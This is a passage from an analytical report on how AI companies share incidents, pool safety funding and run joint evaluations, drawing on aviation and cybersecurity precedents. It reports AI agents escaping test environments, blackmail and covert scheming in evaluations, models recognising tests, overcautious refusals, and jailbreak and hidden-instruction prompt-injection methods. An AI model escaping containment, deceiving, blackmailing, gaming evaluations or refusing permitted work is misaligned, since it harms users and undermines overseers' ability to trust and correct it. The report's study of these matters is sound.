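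The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes similar outputs, including reusable tests, detection rules, recommended settings and response guides. Reviews would cover the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and human operators. In the payroll case, that system matters more than the model, because retraining the agent would leave the password where it was.

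Near misses could be even more useful than completed break-ins, and Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by Muncaster, expects them to provide the most value. They are also the easiest to miss. When an agent attempts forbidden access and is blocked, there is usually no victim to complain, so the event stays inside the company. A company that barely monitors its agents may never "suspect" anything, while one that monitors them closely will find more near misses and look worse if anyone counts reports.

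The draft recommends neutral governance, in which no supplier or part of the industry controls the findings, and treats open and closed models alike. Government agencies could attend as observers. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, Nvidia has since handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The handover removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though most members are still companies that would report.

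By September, the alliance listed SAFE among its active projects (THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026)), but the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a draft open for comment. In October, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, and conceded that some members would ask whether sharing was good for their own business (Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026)).

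Tech.eu found Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI absent from the alliance's list, and their absence matters more than the queue. All four confirmed in September that their agents had escaped from test environments. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's confidentiality rules limit what it could pass between them. SAFE could still learn from companies that deploy the four developers' models, but it would hear about accidents inside the developers' laboratories only if the developers chose to disclose them.

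### What aviation did differently

Supporters of SAFE compare it to aviation, where a failure to share a safety warning once contributed to a fatal crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

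The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and keep no copy. They send an alert if a problem is urgent, and they add reports to a public database without names.

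In return for a report, the FAA waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026). In the terms of the sharing game, the waiver turns reporting from a loss into a gain for the reporter. NASA has received more than two million reports.

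Since 2007 a second programme has pooled data from airlines. MITRE, the non-profit behind ATLAS, combines recordings from aircraft with staff reports and removes the airlines' names. An airline might treat three terrain warnings near one airport as chance, but data from 20 airlines might show 60 in the same place, which would suggest a badly designed route. Each airline can also compare its record with the industry average without seeing any named competitor's record.

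A joint team of US airlines, manufacturers and officials studied accident and incident data to choose safety measures. The team says this work helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better cockpit equipment and training account for part of that fall, and nobody knows how much came from sharing information alone. The number of voluntary reports doesn't show this either, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots trust the reporting system more.

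Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system and that the software around an AI agent is its flight recorder. Aviation handles these two sources separately. NASA collects people's accounts, while flight recordings go to accident investigators and the pooled programme. The difference affects confidentiality, because an aircraft's altitude and speed reveal little about its passengers, but an agent's log may contain a customer's contracts and passwords.

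SAFE also lacks the protection from penalties that encourages pilots to report. Axios found no formal safe harbour in the draft, and Nvidia expects the security industry's habit of sharing to be enough. Copying the aviation waiver would offer limited help, because the FAA can waive its own penalties, but no regulator can stop a customer from leaving or an injured company from suing. The waiver also excludes accidents and crimes, and an AI agent breaking into someone else's system may be both.

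Publishing warnings can also be riskier for AI than for aviation, because a description of an agent's weakness can help an attacker, while a warning about a mountain carries no such risk. Aircraft of one type change little over decades, so a lesson from 1990 may still apply. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so SAFE would have to test whether each old lesson still holds for the new one.

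### The warning from Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which started in 2016, had several advantages that SAFE lacks. It was free and came with the legal protections of the 2015 Act. Companies and agencies connected their systems to a CISA server, which exchanged indicators in STIX format and could hide the sender's identity. Yet many participants received indicators without sending any. In 2020 the Homeland Security inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, criticised this and the lack of context recipients needed to act on the indicators.

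In September 2024 the inspector general reported that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants had fallen sharply and the number of indicators they shared had fallen by more than 90%. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving its data into the system. The inspector general also faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributing organisations.

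An exchange can share many indicators and still depend heavily on one member. Suppose ten members share 1,000 indicators a month, and one of them provides 900. If that member leaves, the exchange loses 90% of its indicators even though nine members remain. The number of companies in the queue is therefore a poor measure of SAFE's success. SAFE would detect trouble earlier by tracking how many companies send reports and what share of the reports comes from the largest sender.

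In a further report in September 2025, the inspector general found that the volume of indicators had recovered, but that much of it came from very few contributors. CISA had also not decided what would happen to the service if the 2015 Act expired. The Act lapsed for six weeks that autumn. When Gold Eagle opened in July 2026, Congress had extended the Act's protections only to 30 September, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, so companies deciding whether to connect to the new federal exchange were assured of less than three months of protection.

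## Pooled money and computing for robustness research

A warning shared through a threat-intelligence exchange helps a company fix one vulnerability at a time. Research on why models can be tricked, and on tests that every developer could use, costs more and may help the funder's rivals as much as the funder. Companies, governments and charities have set up joint funds for some of this work. They also contribute computing, access to models and engineers' time, which are harder to value than cash.

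### Grants and shared tools

The AI Safety Fund funds research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports more basic work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that builds free software for finding and removing harmful content.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | ROOST |
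|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2023 | July 2025 | February 2025 |
| Companies that contribute | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox |
| Other contributors | Three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities and investment funds | Eric Schmidt and several foundations |
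| Total | Over $10 million | £27 million | $28.5 million, partly in kind |
| Who runs it | The Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | The AI Security Institute | ROOST's own staff |
| Output | Two rounds of grants | Grants to 60 projects | Three main tools |

The Meridian Institute, an outside administrator, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members had provided much of the fund's money, took over. The last call for proposals had closed in January. In December the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals. They share over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. The Forum did not publish the individual amounts or the reviewers' names.

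Judging by the titles of its 11 projects, the fund spends only part of its money on robustness in the strict sense. Only two projects clearly test how models hold up against an attacker. Faculty AI is automating red teaming for biological risks, and FAR.AI is measuring what it calls the "safety-adversary gap" in LLMs. Five others measure what AI can do, for example in cyberattacks or in designing experiments. The rest cover monitoring and oversight of AI agents, detection of biological threats, and sanctions among interacting models.

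The Alignment Project is larger, and a government body, the AI Security Institute, selects the projects. It opened with £15 million and grew to £27 million in February 2026, when Microsoft, OpenAI and others joined. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. According to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied. The Institute shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

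GovCon Exec reported in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the Institute expects to run other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore a single round of funding rather than a yearly budget.

ROOST doesn't choose among outside proposals in the same way. Its *Open by Design* describes how technical leads suggest a direction and users and developers comment in public documents and open meetings. A committee of engineers from the wider industry also guides the plans. McKay's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group* put the initial funding at $27 million for four years, a little under $7 million a year. ROOST later gave a figure of $28.5 million, including in-kind contributions.

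Much of ROOST's early output came from companies that already had the software. Discord donated Osprey, a tool for investigating abuse, and ROOST bought Coop, which helps staff review reported content, from a company called Cove. ROOST and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges content against any written policy the user supplies. One company with tens of millions of users estimated that running its own copy of Coop had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. This is only one company's estimate, but it shows why a small company might prefer a shared tool to a commercial one.

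These tools mostly protect the users of online platforms from other users. A chatbot company could use Coop to review suspicious conversations, but that would not make its model harder to jailbreak.

Ownership is clearest at ROOST because anyone may copy, inspect and change its code, so a funder that leaves can't take the tools with it. When they announced their grants, neither the Forum nor the Institute said who would own the results.

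### From question to result

The AI Safety Fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio completed in 2025. The test was meant to assess whether frontier models could enable someone to do dangerous virology work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Ordinary biology exams are a poor guide to this because textbook knowledge is easy to find and laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks leave out.

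SecureBio and its partners collected 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with photographs or other images. Virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of the time, scored about 44%. A developer can learn from such a score that a model's advice may be good enough to need a filter, and rival developers can use the same test to compare their models. But a written test can't show whether a beginner with a model's help could physically carry out the work.

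The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to have produced comparable results, and many fund work on more basic questions. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to know whether a model can learn from human writing without adopting the aims and deceptions found in it. Its design tracks where each piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. One component then proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A model that tracks its sources might also be better at ignoring an instruction hidden in an invoice, but LawZero would have to test that separately.

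Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the training process. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors, much as a ball rolls downhill. Many different sets of weights can give similarly low errors, and developers can't predict which set they will get. Silverstein and a colleague devised a method in which the ball moves without friction and so keeps its energy. This lets researchers calculate the probability that training will end in any particular region of possible weights. The team will test whether the method works on larger models and whether it can steer training towards safer solutions. If it can't steer training this way, it could still make training more predictable without making models more robust.

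### Credits, model access and engineers

A developer can also contribute by letting researchers use its models. The Alignment Project offers researchers cash, cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Credits can pay for experiments that a university could not afford, but researchers can usually spend them only with the donor. A team with credits from one developer can look for attacks on that developer's models but needs other funding to test whether the attacks work on a rival's.

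The largest contribution of this sort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

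Credits cost the donor less than their face value. If running the model costs Anthropic 40 cents for every dollar it charges, $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million, or less if the partners don't use them all. The partners also learn to work with a product they may later buy. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash. According to Liverton Security, $2.5 million of this was for two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation.

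The project concerns the robustness of ordinary software, not LLMs, but it is the clearest test so far of what happens when a developer spends far more on looking for flaws than on fixing them.

After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies that own their code can assign staff to fix it straight away. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, up from an average of about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). AI probably explains much of that increase, but nobody has published how much is due to Glasswing.

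Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Its public count covers scans by Mythos Preview and other Claude models but excludes the partners' own code (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings up to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
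| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything at once, without the outside review. The firms' 94% confirmation rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of most of the reports. The rate also counts real bugs that someone had already reported.

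*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by 532, or just over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the other 4,458 reported vulnerabilities. The backlog is growing, even though some reports are mistakes or too minor to need a patch, and Anthropic thinks it misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

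Outside checks are less favourable. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes, along with 1,654 duplicates, in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The gap between 217 and 629 may be partly due to timing, since Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after maintainers have had time to respond. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

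Claude also appears to overrate the danger of the flaws it finds. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the two highest categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. This makes the early total of 10,000 serious flaws hard to interpret. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust its figures without the underlying data. The ledger partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in advance and anyone can later check that it hasn't changed the record. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, however.

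Some of Glasswing's success may also have come from the extra searching and not from the special model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Using about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits (plausible range three to 13 months). It could not establish a similar lead in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also jumped, and the larger budgets may explain the rise.

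Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage over earlier models lies more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. That is compatible with Garrity's figures, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still overrate many flaws. Epoch AI's view also suggests that a joint fund could have found many of the same problems by buying time on models already on sale, in which case exclusive access to the newest model would matter less than the money.

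Anthropic donated $4 million in cash and provided credits worth up to 25 times as much, but it says human work is the bottleneck. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to slow down. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the cash would pay for 20 engineers for one year.

Other joint efforts put more into repairing flaws. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. In June the Linux Foundation started Akrites, whose founding members lend engineers and give money. The Linux Foundation (2026)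 says Akrites has a shared response team and a single process for reporting flaws.

Engineers are harder to pool than credits, which a company can issue at short notice. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five new coalitions for securing open-source software within two months, so competition for engineers may also be growing.

### How large the sums are

Pooled research funds can be compared with what one frontier developer spends on computing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, or about $1.7 million an hour.

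| Contribution | Amount | Equivalent time under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | 6 hours |
| Alignment Project | $36.3 million | 21 hours |
| ROOST | $28.5 million | 17 hours |
| Linux Foundation grants of March 2026 | $12.5 million | 7 hours |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million | 2 hours |
| Glasswing credits, at most | $100 million | 58 hours |

Excluding the Glasswing credits, these contributions total $91.3 million, about 0.6% of one year of the contract. Several cover more than one year, and many donors share the cost.

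The comparison is limited because the contract is only one of Anthropic's, and its computing may serve customers as well as research. A grant that pays a mathematician's salary may also achieve more per dollar than one that buys computing, and the table leaves out developers' own safety research. Still, the sums are so small beside the contract that a shortage of money in the industry can't explain them, and the free-rider problem is a better explanation.

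On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that followed the July incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* put the number of signatories at over 130. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that they included Anthropic and Google. The signatories asked frontier developers for access to models, training, practical support and "significant funding", according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, and also asked governments for money.

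The signatories include some of the developers they asked to pay, but they named no amount. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether a signatory has done its part, and each can wait for the others. A formula would make contributions easier to check. For example, if Anthropic gave 1% of what it pays under the xAI contract, it would contribute $150 million a year, more than all the cash in the table.

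### Whether funders shape the research

Companies that pay for safety research may get the research they want. They could favour tests of dangers that make their products look powerful, or defences that protect their revenue. They could avoid questions whose answers might cost them money, such as whether a model is safe to release at all. Funders influence research as soon as they decide which topics to invite, even if they never interfere with a result.

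Medicine has much more evidence on this than AI. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. Differences in the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap.

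The finding may not fully apply to AI. Outsiders can rerun a test on a model far more cheaply than they can repeat a clinical trial, if the developer still offers the same version. An AI company's preferred result is also less obvious. A drug company wants its drug to look safe, whereas an AI developer may gain from evidence that its model is dangerously capable, because that evidence also advertises the model's skill.

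One safeguard is an administrator that the companies don't control. The Forum once described the AI Safety Fund as "administered independently" (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*), but this safeguard has been weaker since the Forum took over. The topics of the latest grants date from before the change, but the Forum will now also direct the remaining money, which is reserved for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks (*AI Safety Fund*). The Forum's staff probably know which bottlenecks trouble developers most, but they are less well placed to fund work that might embarrass its members.

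Mixing public and private money gives better protection. OpenAI could withdraw its fifth of the Alignment Project's funding without ending the project, and the Institute put every application through the same review. But the Institute relies on the companies for early access to their models, so it is not wholly independent of them. Public funders also have preferences, and a government that wants a strong AI industry may not be eager to fund research that argues for slowing it down.

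Open publication lets other researchers look for errors and repeat the work, and ROOST's users can inspect all of its code. But publishing funded work reveals nothing about the proposals a fund turned down. The Forum turned down about 90 proposals in its last round. If it published their subjects, with the applicants' consent, outsiders could compare what researchers wanted to study with what the companies' fund supported.

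## Joint evaluations and shared auditing tools

A fund can pay to test a model for dangerous skills, but the reported result also depends on which version the tester receives, who grades the answers and what the developer allows the tester to publish. Auditors and developers have to agree on all three before others can rely on it.

### How an audit runs

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose assistant sent out contact lists after reading malicious invoices, believes it has fixed the problem and asks an auditor to check. They first agree to test something specific, such as whether the assistant sends data to an address its user never mentioned, because nobody can test whether it is "safe" in general. The narrow scope makes the result clearer, but the audit may miss the same attack hidden in a calendar invitation.

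An auditor with an ordinary customer account tests the model and its filters together, so it can't tell which of them stopped an attack. If the developer turns the filters off, the auditor can see what would happen if an attacker got past them. Some auditors also receive a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, to find out what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 had all three kinds of access between them, but none had continuous access for more than three weeks.

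A short evaluation can produce false reassurance. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After more work, it combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and in about half of its attempts it could take over the computer systems the agent had access to in that session.

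For Alder's audit, the auditor writes 400 documents containing hidden instructions. The assistant breaks the rule in 12 of the 400 tests, or 3%. Another 400 documents of the same kind would give a slightly different count, and the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If a rival's model fails 16 of the 400 tests, or 4%, the auditor has not shown that it is worse. The rival's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5 percentage points lower than Alder's to 3.5 points higher. The auditor would need about 5,300 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 3% and 4%.

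Even that calculation is valid only if the tests are independent and the grading is correct. If the 400 documents are 20 rewordings of each of 20 attacks, a single weakness can cause most of the failures, and the interval is too narrow. The grader is usually another LLM, because people can't read thousands of long conversations. If it catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, a measured violation rate of 3% means a true rate of about 2.2%, and roughly a third of the flagged answers are mistakes.

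The last stages are the report and the follow-up. When the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the evaluation's main measurement depended heavily on how METR scored the runs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its conclusions about AI automating research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next report, so readers can check whether Anthropic's argument improved.

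### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison, and both published their results on 27 August.

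The companies tested each other's models through developer interfaces. They relaxed some of the filters around the models but didn't change what the models had learned in training about refusing requests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, where extra instructions and filters might have stopped some of the harmful answers.

| What the test measured | Tester | Main result |
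|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual answers without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused as often as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused much less and made more false statements |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
| Deception in 13 tempting scenarios | OpenAI | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4, with almost no difference between the companies |
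| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most willing; o3 and Sonnet 4 most cautious |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a version adapted for those two models |

How models compare on false answers depends heavily on the measure. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models answered far fewer questions. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. One answers 30 of 100 questions and makes 15 errors, while the other answers all 100 and makes 50. The first model ranks higher if the test counts errors, but lower if it counts correct answers. OpenAI also turned off web browsing, because the questions were almost trivial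 for current models that could browse.

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a simple disguise that asked how people had done the forbidden thing in the past. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers themselves, they concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 came from grading errors. The automatic grader often marked polite redirections as compliance because they were not blunt refusals.

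The scoring method probably magnified the effect of these errors. OpenAI's measure included only the tenth of attempts that the grader judged most harmful. In a set of 1,200 attempts, that is 120. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of all the answers as harmful, all 24 mistakes could be among those 120, making up a fifth of them.

Anthropic relied mainly on an "auditor", a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. The auditor worked from 250 short descriptions of situations to explore, playing the user and inventing a setting for the model under test. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was under test.

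GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and attacks on sporting events when the system prompt encouraged cooperation. A direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 flattered users or agreed with them to a worrying degree, and some came to encourage users who described what looked like delusions. But o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models in a second experiment, in which an auditor chose its own lines of attack 50 times per model.

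Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Each had used its own testing tools with few changes, so the other company's models worked under unfamiliar conditions. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of Anthropic's conversations when they tried to use software tools, almost certainly because Anthropic had built the tool-use format for Claude. Anthropic's tests also couldn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of secret sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this limitation.

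A company's tests can also be unusually hard on its own models. OpenAI had designed nearly all of its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. A rival's model may do well on such a test because it has different weaknesses. The most useful findings are therefore those that a company's own tests were least likely to produce, such as the Claude models' weakness to questions about the past.

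Neither company appears to have published a second exchange of this kind. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising, and they thought publishing test materials would reach more people. Commercial disputes can also hinder such coordination. In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. Anthropic still allowed access for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

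Testing across companies continued in other forms. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), based on work with the evaluator Apollo Research, found that o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. Further training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some of the improvement may come from models getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

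The 2025 exchange covered only released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Testing a rival's model before release would be more useful, but it would reveal the rival's plans and could raise competition law issues. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI partly avoided these problems by giving access to an intermediary, METR, instead of to each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

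### Three shared tools

OpenAI found the exchange fairly straightforward to run but thought standard software would make another one easier. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as free software in 2024, meets much of this need. An Inspect test has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers. A "solver" determines how the model works on each task, including which tools it may use. A "scorer" marks the result by comparing it with the correct answer or by using another model to grade it.

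In Alder's audit, the dataset would hold the 400 documents, the solver would give the assistant a simulated mailbox, and the scorer would check whether any message went to an outside address. Inspect would calculate the failure rate with an estimate of its uncertainty and record every conversation. Birch could run the same file on its own model by changing the model's name. Inspect makes the test repeatable, but repeating it doesn't show whether the 400 documents resemble real attacks.

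Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses a method similar to that of the auditor in the exchange with OpenAI. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an assistant discovering fraud in its employer's accounts. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A second model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other qualities. Petri is well suited to finding behaviour nobody thought to write a test for, but its scores are less suited to comparing models because the auditor holds a different conversation with each one. Bowman and colleagues likewise said that absolute scores in their exercise had no meaning and that only clear differences between models were informative.

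AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. It puts the same questions to every model. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test. A group of specially trained models classifies the answers, and MLCommons grades each tested model by comparing its rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system built from smaller open models.

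If the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, a model is "very good" if its own rate is below 1%, "good" between 1% and 3%, "fair" between 3% and 6%, and "poor" above that. Only "excellent" has a fixed limit, 0.1%. A company choosing a chatbot can understand these grades without reading a technical report. But a bank whose customers mostly ask about mortgages may learn little from an average that includes questions about weapons.

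Common tests make results comparable and save money because developers don't each have to write their own. But a company can improve its score by training on the practice prompts, and its model may be no safer on other prompts. If a model fails 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of a hidden set, the gap suggests that it has partly learned the test. Hidden prompts are useful only while developers haven't seen them, and a developer that hosts its own model could recognise them in its logs unless it agrees not to log the test.

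Developers who share a test can also all miss the same flaws. Suppose two developers' models have the same flaws, and each developer uses a different test that misses 20% of them. If the tests miss flaws independently and the developers exchange results, together they will overlook only 4%. If they use the same test, they will overlook 20%. A faulty grader causes a similar problem when everyone adopts it. It is therefore better for companies to share the software that runs tests than to agree on one set of questions. Competitions such as Gray Swan's can add attacks that no developer had prepared for.

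### Auditors inside the companies

None of these tools lets an outsider see how a developer trains its models or responds when staff raise a concern. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by agents running on OpenAI's models, made this lack of access much harder to defend. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days. They spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They changed their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, though they said the edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced their decisions.

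When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he promised that evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. But the Indian Express reports that both companies were still negotiating for strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

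On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

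| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
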